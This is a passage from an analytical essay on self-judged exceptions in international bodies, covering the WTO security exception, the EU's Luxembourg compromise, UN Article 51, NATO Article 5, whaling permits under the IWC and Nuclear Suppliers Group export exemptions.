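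WTO members would adopt this as an "authoritative interpretation", which requires the support of three quarters of them, or 125 of 166. In practice, they decide almost everything by consensus. Opponents could also object that members must not use interpretations to avoid the stricter rules for amending the treaty, and a clause that no panel can apply closely resembles an amendment.

The American case rests partly on the claim that litigation over security is futile, because no government will withdraw a measure it thinks it needs. The record since 2019 is consistent with this. But the United States helped create that record by appealing to a body it had left without members, and its tariffs on Norwegian and Swiss steel are a poor example of a measure no government could give up. A stronger American argument is that judging wars and alliances draws a trade organisation into disputes it cannot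 resolve and may damage it as a place to negotiate.

Maruyama and Wolff sympathise with much of the American position but call it untenable for an exception to be unreviewable "simply based on its being invoked". Many members hold this view as firmly as the United States holds the opposite one. They worry that a government could withdraw any concession it had negotiated with its partners without owing them compensation.

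An American paper from December 2024 had partly met this worry by pointing affected members to a "non-violation" complaint, in which a country claims compensation for a lawful measure that it could not have expected. The 2026 text quoted in the blog does not mention this remedy, and the blog asks whether the Trump administration still supports it. Without it, the proposal is considerably harsher on the other members.

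Ministers had the chance to discuss these questions at the WTO's 14th ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. They closed it without an overall declaration or agreement on the main subjects (World Economic Forum, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026). A plan to keep discussing reform also failed. According to the Centre for European Reform (2026), the United States refused to endorse the plan without a deal on customs duties for digital trade, and the links between trade and security "barely featured" in the discussions. A Third World Network report describes the United States as wanting a procedural result, with later work based on each member's own submissions.

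Ministers did not take up the Appellate Body either. According to EIN Presswire's *Ministers exchange views on key WTO topics, consider paths forward at MC14*, many members had preferred to resume that work after the conference, "once the time is right".

Nothing had changed by late October. *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences, ended its 5–6 October meeting without any concrete decision on reform. The WTO's (2026) account of a session on 23 October lists four subjects for reform talks and does not mention the security exception, although members discussed American proposals under one of the four.

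Talks on dispute settlement run separately. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) shows no reported progress in them since December 2024. According to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026), the delegates agreed in September 2026 that they first needed to relearn how the system had worked. The members now aim for some kind of result at their next conference, in 2028.

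### Good faith, retaliation or a committee

If the members ever negotiate over the clause, they could keep the 2019 test, in which a panel checks whether there is an emergency and whether the government has given plausible reasons for its measure. The test gives governments a lot of room, as Russia's victory shows, but still lets a panel distinguish measures taken over a break in relations from tolerance of a pirate sports channel. However, it needs a court whose rulings the strongest members accept.

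Under Maruyama and Wolff's proposal, nobody would judge whether a security measure was justified, but each member it harmed could immediately raise its own barriers against the invoking country by an equivalent amount. As with the penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's escape clause, a government would keep a security measure it badly needed and drop a tariff that was worth less to it than what it lost through retaliation.

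The European Union, Canada, Mexico, China and others responded to the 2018 US metal tariffs with their own tariffs within months. The United States lifted its tariffs on Canada and Mexico in 2019 and eased those on the EU in 2021, in deals that also ended or suspended the retaliation. The United States had other motives too, such as wanting Canada and Mexico to ratify a new trade agreement. Still, the deals changed American conduct, which the 2022 rulings did not do.

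This retaliation was probably illegal. In 2023 panels found that China and Turkey had broken WTO rules, because the right they claimed to retaliate immediately applies to safeguards and not to security measures. Both countries appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear cases, so the rulings have not taken effect. An explicit right to rebalance would therefore legalise what large members do anyway, and might limit how far they go.

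A rebalancing rule would do much less for small members than for large ones. In 1984 Nicaragua bought $133 million of American goods, well under a tenth of one per cent of American exports. The embargo then cut off nearly all of that trade, and the United States told the GATT panel that permission to retaliate would be meaningless. Nicaragua made a better proposal, that other members be allowed to give its products special access to their markets. A rebalancing rule could include such a right, so that a victim too small to retaliate would at least get compensation from other members.

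The mildest reform would be a political committee where a member reports its security measure and answers questions from other members, but nobody issues a verdict. WTO committees on product standards and food safety already work like this, and governments settle many complaints there without litigation. A committee would also give researchers a better count of invocations than they have now. With advance notice, the invoking government could learn from the other members that it had misread the situation.

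A committee would be a worse judge than a panel. When GATT's members voted on a security claim in 1949, they divided largely along political lines, and in 1986 their Council could not agree on anything. Under consensus, the invoking member could block any criticism. A committee that only collects notices and questions avoids this problem. It could also work alongside a right to rebalance, since the other members need to know about a measure before they can plan an equivalent response.

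## Exceptions in bodies that vote: the EU Council, the UN Security Council and NATO

The Council of the European Union, the UN Security Council and NATO's governing council make collective decisions, but in each of them a single member has had some ground for acting on its own judgment. In the EU Council, a government that claimed an important interest could stop a vote for everyone. A state that invokes self-defence at the UN exempts only itself, and a NATO ally chooses how much to contribute to a decision it has already supported.

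### The Luxembourg compromise

The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in 1957, allowed the Council of Ministers to decide many more subjects by qualified majority from 1 January 1966. The six members had 17 votes between them, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. France had four, so the other five could outvote it unless a member other than Luxembourg, which had only one vote, took its side.

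President de Gaulle objected to this change and to a plan that would have given the Commission and the European Parliament more power over the budget. He also feared that a majority might undo the common agricultural policy, which France had worked hard to obtain. In July 1965 France recalled its representative and began boycotting the Council, which became known as the "empty chair" crisis. According to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, France returned to talks six months later because of the risks of isolation and the effect on its economy.

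In Luxembourg that January, the six agreed that when a majority vote would touch a member's "very important interests", they would try, within a reasonable time, to find a solution that everyone could accept. France added that the discussion must then continue until all agreed. The other five did not accept this, so the text recorded the disagreement and announced that work would resume. It did not define "very important interests" or provide for arbitration. A British minister told Parliament in 1974 that the compromise was only a "practical understanding" and did not formally modify the treaties (Hansard, 1974).

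The voting rules therefore stayed as written while members' conduct changed. *Voting in the Council of Ministers of the European Communities* (Deniau, 1984) describes how every member came to claim the veto that France had claimed openly, even on small matters, because each state judged for itself what its interests were. In the terms used so far, this was an informal veto with a self-judged ground, not a unilateral exception.

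### How much the Council still voted

Estimates of how often ministers voted after 1966 differ widely. *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024) collects them. A former Belgian ambassador estimated six to ten majority decisions from 1966 to 1974 and around 35 from 1974 to 1979. A senior legal official remembered a few isolated votes a year, rising to about ten in 1980, yet the Commission described majority voting as standard practice by 1977. Anthony Teasdale thought governments had formally invoked the compromise perhaps ten times in fifteen years, but that hundreds of proposals had failed without anyone needing to invoke it.

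Golub and Ovádek tested whether the Luxembourg compromise had imposed unanimity on all Council decisions by measuring how fast proposals moved. Vote counts can't settle the question, because a minister who expects to lose may give way before anyone calls a vote. They followed 1,616 proposals that the Commission made between 1973 and 1976. The treaty allowed the Council to decide about 70 per cent of them by majority. If the compromise had imposed unanimity on everything, those proposals should have moved no faster than the rest.

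Among proposals still pending after three months, the rate of adoption was about 70 per cent higher for those open to a majority vote than for those that needed unanimity. If a proposal that needed unanimity had a 10 per cent chance of adoption in the following month, a comparable one open to a majority vote had a chance of 16 or 17 per cent.

At their Paris summit in December 1974, the heads of government renounced the practice of making every decision depend on unanimous consent. The gap in speed was about the same before and after, and Golub and Ovádek conclude that the practice had been uncommon. They cite a Commission review from before the summit, which found only five proposals that governments were improperly blocking with veto threats.

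That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The treaty's drafters may have reserved unanimity for the subjects they expected to disagree on, and decisions on those subjects would be slow under any voting rule. The data also begin seven years after the compromise, so they can't show how fast the Council would have worked without it.

The Council could also change the voting rule. Golub and Ovádek found 21 proposals on agricultural tariffs that the Commission had based on a treaty article allowing a majority vote. The Council moved 19 of them to an article that almost always required unanimity. In one of these cases, in 1975, Ireland opposed lower tariffs on several kinds of fish. A Commission official reported that the prospect of a vote had made the Irish more flexible. Yet the Council adopted the measure under the unanimity article, and set the duty on mackerel at 15 per cent instead of the proposed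 12, and on herring at 12 per cent instead of 8.

So both rules seem to have influenced the result, and the old view that the Council was paralysed is probably wrong. Van Middelaar also rejects that view in *Spanning the River* and treats the crisis as a draw that left Europe stronger.

### Britain loses a vote

In May 1982 the agriculture ministers of the Community, which by then had ten members, had to set farm prices for the year. Britain accepted most of the package but withheld its agreement because it wanted a larger rebate on its contribution to the Community budget, and it claimed a very important national interest. On 18 May the Belgian minister chairing the meeting called a vote anyway. Francis Pym, the British foreign secretary, said in a speech recorded in Hansard's *European Community* that the Council had never before held a vote despite such a claim.

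Peter Walker, the British agriculture minister, told the House of Commons the next day that Denmark and Greece had protested alongside Britain and that seven states had gone ahead with the vote (Hansard, 1982). A qualified majority required 45 of 63 votes. Britain had ten, Greece five and Denmark three, which left the seven with exactly 45. The vote would have failed if Luxembourg, which had only two votes, had also refused to take part.

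This arithmetic fits the explanation of the veto that Reestman and Beukers give in *Not dead yet. Revisiting the ‘Luxembourg Veto’ and its Foundations* (2017). They argue that the veto rested on an informal promise among some governments, including France and Britain, to help each other form a blocking minority when one of them claimed a vital interest. It was never a right that one state could impose. In 1982 France and Ireland declined to help Britain because its real complaint had nothing to do with farm prices. The compromise let each state judge its own interests, but a state needed partners to block a vote, and those partners could examine its claim.

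Britain, a large member that had opposed the majority decision, then accepted it and acted accordingly. Walker called the vote a violation of the Community's conventions and estimated that it would cost the British budget about £120 million a year, but he told the Commons that the ministers had legally passed the prices, which would become law that night.

Walker also complained that Britain, Denmark and Greece had all joined believing that the veto existed. British governments had told voters so in official papers in 1971 and 1975. This somewhat supports the insurance hypothesis, since an informal protection apparently made it easier to persuade voters to accept membership, but we can't know whether Britain would have stayed out without it.

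The Single European Act, a treaty revision that took effect in 1987, extended majority voting to more subjects, and ministers began to use it more. The veto became rare but didn't vanish. Reestman and Beukers report that Britain blocked a directive on artists' resale rights in 1999, and that France and Britain supported Spain against another on air safety in the same year. In 2014, David Cameron tried and failed to stop Jean-Claude Juncker from becoming president of the Commission. President Hollande had replied to Cameron that the choice of a president would not determine a country's future.

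A state can also resist after the vote. In September 2015 the Council adopted a scheme to relocate 160,000 refugees from Italy and Greece, over the opposition of Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic. None of them invoked the Luxembourg compromise, but the Slovak prime minister said he would not apply the quotas. Governments relocated only about 35,000 people, partly out of reluctance and partly because the centres for registering arrivals worked badly. The Court of Justice upheld the scheme in 2017. In 2020, long after the scheme had expired, the Court ruled against three of the states that had refused to take part.

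### Vital reasons and emergency brakes

Later treaties turned parts of the compromise into written procedures. The EU decides most foreign policy questions unanimously. On the few open to a majority vote, a member can stop the vote by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The EU's foreign policy chief then looks for a solution, and if that fails, the Council may refer the question to the heads of government, who decide unanimously. There appears to be no record of a member formally using this clause, but this is weak evidence about its effect, because ministers hardly ever vote on foreign policy.

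In foreign policy, the EU also allows something much closer to a unilateral exception. A member may abstain and declare that it will not apply a decision, while accepting that the decision commits the Union. Cyprus did this in 2008 over the EU mission to Kosovo, as did Austria, Ireland and Malta in 2022 over weapons for Ukraine. Hungary could have done the same, but that would have let the other members go ahead. From 2023 it instead blocked further payments from the fund that reimbursed members for those weapons.

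The Lisbon Treaty introduced the emergency brakes in criminal law in 2009. A member that "considers" that a draft directive would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system can have it referred to the heads of government, which suspends the legislative procedure. If they can't agree within four months, at least nine members may go ahead among themselves. Öberg (2021), in *Exit, voice and consensus*, reviewed all the criminal legislation adopted under the articles that contain the brakes and found that no state had used them.

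Belgium and Poland each had good grounds to pull the brake. Belgium argued that a directive on suspects' access to a lawyer conflicted with central principles of its investigation system, and Poland made a similar objection to a directive on legal aid. Each abstained and let the directive pass. Öberg infers that pulling the brake alone does a government more political harm than joining a blocking minority. The other states' right to proceed without it may add to that harm, because the state that pulls the brake could lose its say over the rules while the others still adopt them.

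The brakes may still have influenced the texts. Governments that objected to covering tax fraud in one directive won a version limited to serious cross-border cases, and another directive ended up less ambitious on trials held in a defendant's absence. But ministers usually make concessions to avoid open dissent anyway. Öberg cites findings that only 20 to 25 per cent of the Council's legislative acts draw any opposition. To isolate the effect of the brake, we would have to compare these concessions with concessions on subjects decided by majority vote without a brake.

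### Article 51's two conditions

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. A substantive decision needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. Alongside this procedure, Article 51 of the UN Charter, which some drafts for AI agreements also cite, preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". *Non-forcible measures and the law of self-defence* sets out limits on this right, including that the state must report what it has done to the Council and that the right is suspended once the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace and security.

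The report comes after the act, so it doesn't prevent the act, but it leaves a record. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) catalogues these letters from October 1945 to the end of 2018. According to its abstract, there were more than 400, which is between five and six a year.

The average doesn't show that the letters come in clusters. About ten governments sent letters about the campaign against Islamic State in Syria between 2014 and 2016. Counting each of these letters as a separate use of force, when they all concern one conflict, would exaggerate the growth of unilateral action. Unreported uses of force, on the other hand, make the count too low. Reporting appears to have become more regular after 1986, when the International Court of Justice, in the Nicaragua case, treated a missing report as a sign that a state might not have believed it was acting in self-defence.

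The Security Council has no duty to answer letters in which states claim self-defence, and it usually doesn't. It affirmed the right of self-defence after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and after the attacks of September 2001. It condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and of the Palestinian headquarters in Tunis in 1985, both of which Israel had justified as self-defence. These cases are well-known exceptions, so they can't be used to calculate a reliable response rate.

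When states don't respond to a letter invoking Article 51, their silence is hard to interpret. Lewis and colleagues argue for a strong presumption that it does not amount to legal acceptance, partly because some states don't learn that a letter has arrived. The question has become more pressing as governments use Article 51 to justify operations against armed groups in other states without those states' consent. Modirzadeh spoke at the UN about the possible legal consequences of such silence (Harvard Law School's *Modirzadeh briefs UN on self-defense and state silence*).

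The second condition leaves open who decides whether the Council has done enough. In April 1982 the Council demanded that Argentina withdraw its troops from the Falkland Islands. Argentina stayed, and Britain argued that its right of self-defence continued because the demand had not worked. In June, with British troops close to victory, Britain and the United States vetoed a call for a ceasefire. A permanent member can therefore veto a decision that would end its own exception.

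States have used Article 51 repeatedly in the past two years. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites and told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Iran cited the same article to justify its missile attacks. The Council held meetings but adopted no resolution on the strikes. In 2026, as the US-Israeli war against Iran spread across the Gulf, the Better World Campaign, an American group that promotes support for the UN, wrote that governments were invoking Article 51 more often than at any time in decades. This may well be right, but the Harvard catalogue ends in 2018 and so cannot confirm it.

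### Does the veto or the exception stop the Council?

Article 51 has arguably done the Security Council little harm, because the veto had already kept it from acting. On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and sent the Council a speech by President Putin that invoked Article 51. The next day eleven members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion, and Russia vetoed it. Without a right of self-defence in the Charter, Russia would have needed another legal argument, but its veto would still have blocked the resolution.

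The clause's history also supports this view. The first plan for the Charter did not include it. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Latin American governments worried that a single permanent member could veto help for a neighbour under attack, and this concern was a major reason for Article 51. Its drafters expected the Council to deadlock, so it is unsurprising that broad use of the exception and deadlock in the Council coincide.

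When the permanent members agree, the exception doesn't seem to displace the Council. After Iraq occupied Kuwait, American and British officials believed they could lawfully use force under Article 51 at Kuwait's request. They still spent months obtaining the resolution of November 1990 that authorised it. This fits well with Thompson's account of why powerful states use councils, since approval made it easier for Arab governments to join the coalition.

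The argument has a weak point, however, because a permanent member's decision to veto depends on what happens if the Council does nothing. Voeten's model implies that a state with a good outside option will hold out for better terms. If Article 51 gives the United States or Russia a respectable way to act alone, deadlock harms them less. Some vetoes may therefore be partly an effect of the exception, though nobody can observe how many.

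### NATO after September 2001

NATO's 32 members decide by consensus, without voting. The secretary general often circulates a draft that takes effect unless an ally objects by a deadline. Diplomats call such an objection "breaking silence". Article 5 of NATO's treaty declares an armed attack on one ally in Europe or North America to be an attack on all, and obliges each to assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". American senators wanted this wording in 1949 so that Congress would keep the power to decide whether to go to war.

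Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty requires each NATO member to help an ally that is attacked, but lets it judge for itself how much help is necessary. A member might meet the requirement by sending a diplomatic note. This discretion differs a little from an exception because the member is still obliged to help.

NATO invoked Article 5 for the first time after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The allies agreed the next day that it would apply if the attack had come from abroad, and on 2 October, after an American briefing, they confirmed that it had. Two days later they accepted eight American requests, including shared intelligence, overflight rights, and access to ports and airfields. NATO radar aircraft with crews from thirteen countries patrolled American airspace from October to the following May, and allied ships began patrolling the eastern Mediterranean.

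The United States, not NATO, ran the war in Afghanistan, which began on 7 October. Britain took part from the start, and other allies joined later by offering forces individually. American commanders remembered how allied governments had argued over targets during the Kosovo air campaign of 1999, and they preferred to choose their partners. The allies had made their collective decision quickly and unanimously, but the most important action took place outside it.

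NATO took command of the separate international security force in Afghanistan in 2003. Every ally had approved the mission, but governments again kept some discretion, this time by attaching "caveats" to their troops that limited how commanders could use them, such as a ban on fighting outside a certain region. Commanders complained that these restrictions left the fighting in the south to a few countries, and at a summit in Riga in 2006 some governments agreed to relax them.

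NATO's members failed to reach consensus early in 2003, when the United States asked the alliance to plan for the defence of Turkey in case of a war with Iraq. France, Belgium and Germany objected under the silence procedure on 10 February, because they thought that planning would imply that war was inevitable. Six days later the allies moved the decision to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left the alliance's military structure in 1966, and Belgium and Germany gave way. The allies had no prospect of agreeing on the invasion itself, which the United States and Britain launched in March with a coalition that included Poland and Denmark but not France or Germany.

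Discretion can also make agreement easier. In 2011 NATO took command of the air campaign in Libya, although Germany opposed military intervention. Germany could let the decision pass and keep its own aircraft at home. Only eight of the 28 allies flew strike missions. If consensus had obliged every member to fight, Germany would probably have objected, which might have prevented the operation.

### Separating exceptions from deadlock

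How much these bodies matter in practice depends heavily on what a member can obtain alone. No government can pass a European regulation by itself. A minister who blocked a vote in Brussels could keep the existing rules but could not get new ones, and France itself ended its boycott of the Council after six months. The need for agreement on new rules probably kept most business inside the Council even when vetoes were easy to claim. By contrast, a state with an air force can bomb a neighbour without the Security Council's approval. A NATO ally is in an intermediate position because it can fight without the alliance but may want its bases, radar aircraft and political support.

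How much decisions influence a dissenting member follows a similar order. Britain applied the farm prices it had voted against, but in 2015 several governments refused a decision they would have had to carry out on their own territory. Belgium and Germany dropped their objection over Turkey, but NATO's failure to agree on Iraq did not stop the United States. In the Security Council, a permanent member never faces a binding decision against itself, so we can't observe whether it would obey one.

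The effect on other members is harder to judge. The French veto spread to the other five members, and later to new ones, apparently by imitation. When Israel, the United States and Iran all cite Article 51 in the same war, each may be responding to the last attack rather than imitating the others. In NATO, troops with caveats expose other countries' troops to more danger, which gives those countries' governments a reason to add caveats of their own, but these governments may also have added them because their voters disliked the war.

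In all three bodies, the unilateral exception and the deadlock have a common cause. France demanded a veto because it disagreed with its partners about farming and sovereignty. Governments wrote Article 51 because they expected vetoes, and the American Senate insisted on discretion because it did not want Europeans to commit American troops. Comparing these bodies with ones that lack such clauses would therefore raise the same selection problem as the treaty comparisons.

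Wars in which no permanent member has a large stake are a better test, because a veto is less likely. Ethiopia and Eritrea both claimed self-defence in their border war, but the Council still imposed an arms embargo on both in May 2000 and later sent peacekeepers. When Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days in July 2025, each also claiming self-defence, the Council held a closed meeting and adopted no resolution, while Malaysia and the United States brokered a ceasefire. Researchers could separate the letters in the Harvard catalogue sent by permanent members and the states they protect from those sent by other states, and compare how often the Council acted in each group. If it acted just as rarely when the sender was unprotected, the veto could not fully explain its inaction.

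## Exceptions to bans and supply controls: whaling and nuclear exports

In the Security Council, the veto makes it hard to tell how much self-defence claims matter by themselves. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) is easier to study because no member has a veto and the Commission publishes the catches that governments report under each exception to its whaling ban. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can veto common decisions but license their own exports.

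### A ban that is hard to pass and hard to lift

The 1946 whaling convention sets catch limits in a schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend by three quarters of the votes cast. In July 1982 the members voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial limit at zero from the 1985/86 Antarctic season. The ban received one more than the 24 votes it needed. Eight countries still had whaling industries, and all but Spain voted against the ban, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*.

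The limits stay at zero "until the Commission decides otherwise", according to the text reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, an American agency. Raising them also takes three quarters of the votes, so a minority can now keep the ban in force. Supporters of whaling won a 33 to 32 vote for a non-binding declaration that the ban was "no longer necessary" (Green Left's *Whaling moratorium threatened*). Japan's 2018 attempt to lift the ban lost by 41 votes to 27, and it needed 51 of those 68 votes to pass (The Canary).

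The rule frustrates opponents of whaling as well. At the 2026 meeting in Hobart, a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short (Rhein-Zeitung, *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*). The sponsors of a resolution to reopen commercial whaling withdrew it on the last day (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

Members could also avoid the ban by objecting to it. The convention gives them ninety days to do so after an amendment, according to the text in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946). Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, so the ban did not bind them. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan did so in 1986, after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of its fishing waters.

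Norway kept its objection but stopped commercial whaling after 1987. It resumed in 1993 and has since set quotas that the IWC has not approved, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigns against whaling. Iceland had not objected in time. It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the ban, as an objection in 1982 would have done.

### Permits that governments grant themselves

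Article VIII of the convention lets any government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers it "thinks fit". The government must report each permit to the IWC. Since 1979 it has also had to submit proposed permits in advance to the IWC's Scientific Committee, which can comment on them but can't reject them. When its scientists disagree, the committee generally doesn't adopt the majority's view.

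Japan killed 840 whales under permit in the 31 years before the ban, or about 27 a year, according to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*. From 1987 to 2019 it killed about 17,600, or roughly 550 a year. The wording of Article VIII had not changed, but Japan could no longer hunt commercially, which made a little-used clause valuable. A researcher who studied only the clause's wording or the years before 1986 would have missed this risk.

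The following figures, added up from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*, leave out aboriginal hunting and illegal catches.

| Season began in | Scientific permits | Objection or reservation | Japan outside the IWC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 185 | 6,176 | – | 6,361 |
| 1987 | 373 | 1,182 | – | 1,555 |
| 1988 | 348 | 0 | – | 348 |
| 1993 | 399 | 157 | – | 556 |
| 1998 | 490 | 625 | – | 1,115 |
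| 2005 | 1,282 | 639 | – | 1,921 |
| 2010 | 445 | 676 | – | 1,121 |
| 2014 | 196 | 897 | – | 1,093 |
| 2018 | 640 | 606 | – | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 0 | 729 | 270 | 999 |

Japan took about 95 per cent of all whales killed under permit, and Iceland, Norway and South Korea took the rest. Norway had little need for permits once it resumed hunting under its objection, and it stopped issuing them after 1994.

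The IWC repeatedly asked governments to reconsider their permits. A 1986 resolution stated that the products of research whaling should be used mainly for local consumption, but Iceland exported most of its whale products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). Resolutions in 1987 and 1989 called on Iceland to reconsider its catches. Iceland's catches fell from 116 whales in 1986 to 68 in 1989 and then stopped, though boycotts of Icelandic fish may have contributed more to this than the resolutions did.

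In February 1988 the members voted by post, 19 to 6, to urge Japan to stop its Antarctic hunt (The Press' *Whaling ballot* (1988)). Japan had already cut its plan from more than 800 minke whales to 300, and it took 273 that season. Criticism may therefore have reduced the programme, but didn't stop it. Japan raised its target to about 400 in 1995 and 850 in 2005, despite further resolutions.

### What the Court reviewed and what it left to Japan

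Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010 over JARPA II, an Antarctic whaling programme with a target of 850 minke whales a year and an allowance for 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Like the trade cases about "which it considers", the judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) depended on how broadly to read a few words. The Court held that a government may decide whether to grant a permit and on what conditions, but that whether the killing is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

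The Court reviewed only whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for the aims Japan had stated. It did not judge whether the research was important or whether Japan had chosen the best way of doing it. It accepted that collecting some of the data required killing whales. It also held that a programme could qualify even if the meat was sold and officials had motives besides research.

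The Court held by 12 votes to 4 that JARPA II failed this test. Japan had doubled the minke whale sample, although the programme's aims largely overlapped with those of its predecessor, and the Court found no evidence that Japan had studied how far other methods could replace killing. Actual catches bore little relation to the targets. They fell from 853 minke whales in the first season to 103 in 2012/13, and the fleet caught 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan kept the targets but maintained that the smaller catches could still yield useful results. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers, neither of them related to its aims.

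Australia argued in court that the resolutions limited what Article VIII allowed. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Whaling in the Antarctic* because many of the resolutions had passed without Japan's support. But the Court also held that members must give due regard to recommendations to assess non-lethal methods, and it counted Japan's failure to do so against the programme. Japan had joined in adopting a resolution that recommended this, which therefore restrained it more than the resolutions passed over its opposition.

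The Court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and issue no more under that programme. It declined to add a general order against unscientific whaling, because Japan already had that obligation. Japan complied and caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15.

Japan then drew up a new programme to kill 333 minke whales a year. The International Whaling Commission had asked members to wait until it had considered any new proposal, and an expert panel was not convinced that the whales had to be killed, but the fleet sailed in December 2015. In October, Japan had excluded disputes over living marine resources from its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, so Australia could no longer sue again on that basis.

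The new target was about 60 per cent below the old one, but the fleet caught more whales than in recent seasons. It took an average of 334 a season from 2015/16 to 2018/19, compared with 198 minke whales a season in the last four seasons of JARPA II, when protesters' ships obstructed the hunt. The Court had treated the gap between targets and catches as evidence against Japan, and Japan now met its target almost exactly every year. The judgment seems to have improved the programme's documentation more than it reduced the number of whales killed, although without it the fleet might eventually have returned to catching 850 a season.

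Japan left the IWC in June 2019, after losing the vote on the ban, and began commercial whaling in its own waters. Its catch fell from 640 whales in 2018 to about 300 a year from 2020 to 2022, because it had stopped whaling in the Antarctic. Outside the IWC, it would have struggled to defend whaling on the high seas, since the law of the sea requires states to work through appropriate international organisations to conserve whales. The exception had therefore allowed Japan, for several decades, to catch more whales than it caught after withdrawing.

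Japan has since expanded its hunt, adding fin whales in 2024. IWC members responded that year with their first resolution on commercial whaling in more than twenty years. Japan no longer had a vote when the resolution passed by 37 votes to 12 (Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*).

### Did the ban reduce catches?

Even in 2005, the year with the largest catch after 1987, whalers killed 70 per cent fewer whales than in 1986. The fall is larger if measured from the start of the 1980s, when the annual catch was above 10,000. So the exceptions did not cancel the ban, but we can't credit the ban with the whole decline. Catches had been falling since the early 1960s, as whales became scarce and the IWC cut its limits. Demand for the meat has weakened too. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing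 protest* (2026) reports that Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025 partly because of weak demand, and resumed in June 2026.

Catches by individual countries are a better test of the whaling ban than the total catch. The total fell by about 6,000 whales between 1986 and 1988, and the Soviet Union, which caught 3,028 whales in its last Antarctic season, accounted for half of that fall. The Soviet government had objected to the ban, so it was not obliged to stop whaling.

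Japan caught 2,769 whales in 1986 and 241 in 1988, after it had withdrawn its objection to the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling. American law let the government cut fishing rights in American waters for countries that undermined the whaling convention, so the commission's vote for the ban gave the United States a legal basis for threatening Japan. By 1988 the United States was reserving those waters for its own boats, and the threat was no longer effective. Japan's catch under scientific permits grew to 1,243 whales in 2005, 45 per cent of its total catch in 1986.

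I therefore attribute most of Japan's decline, and some of the decline elsewhere, to the ban backed by American pressure. At its peak, the catch under the research exception offset almost half of Japan's reduction. Japan announced its research programme soon after agreeing to withdraw its objection, so the exception may also have made it more willing to accept the ban. If so, some of the permit catch was needed to end a larger commercial hunt.

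### Fuel for Tarapur and reactors for Pakistan

Suppliers of nuclear technology founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Its 48 members adopt common guidelines by consensus, but the guidelines aren't legally binding, and each government decides on its own export licences. Since 1992 the guidelines have barred most nuclear exports to countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers unless the recipient places all its nuclear facilities under international inspection. India and Pakistan both refuse to do so.

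The 1992 rule has an exception for exports "essential for the safe operation of existing facilities". The supplier should inform the other members and, if appropriate, consult them, but it doesn't need their consent. Russia relied on this exception in 2001 to send about 58 tonnes of fuel to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. According to the US State Department, 32 of the 34 governments at a meeting in December 2000 had expressed strong concern that the sale would breach Russia's commitments, and only Belarus had sided with Russia.

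The safety argument was weak, because a reactor that runs out of fuel can shut down. If a fuel shortage counts as a safety problem, the exception covers almost any operating reactor. The objections may have had a delayed effect. Russia turned down an Indian request for more fuel in 2004, citing the group's rules, and didn't use the exception again until 2006. By then the United States was also seeking to open nuclear trade with India.

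China relied on a different exception, for contracts that a supplier made before it accepted the rule. It joined the group in 2004, a few weeks after signing a contract for a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, and the other members accepted that this reactor was exempt. China later agreed to build two more at Chashma and argued that an older cooperation agreement covered them. American officials replied that the additional reactors went beyond what China had disclosed when it joined.

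China built them anyway, then built two much larger reactors near Karachi, and work on another at Chashma began in December 2024. The exception for old contracts should have shrunk as suppliers completed them, but it grew because China treated a general promise to cooperate as a contract for reactors that nobody had yet planned. A list of exempt projects, agreed when China joined, would have made this much harder.

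### The exemption that members approved together

When the United States wanted to sell nuclear technology to India, it could not simply license its own companies, because Congress had made the trade conditional on a consensus decision by the suppliers. As with whaling and fishing rights, a powerful member's domestic law made the collective procedure matter in practice.

In August 2008, the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group failed to agree on an exemption for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those asking for stricter conditions. The members approved the exemption two weeks later, after heavy American lobbying and a public Indian promise to maintain its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. The final text required members to tell one another about the exports they approved.

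Prior approval kept the decision inside the group and preserved its voting procedure, but the members who gave way accepted a broad exemption from the rule that the procedure was meant to protect. Russia's earlier fuel shipment covered two old reactors, whereas the 2008 decision allowed civilian nuclear trade with India in unlimited quantities. Imported fuel for power stations can also free a country's own uranium for weapons.

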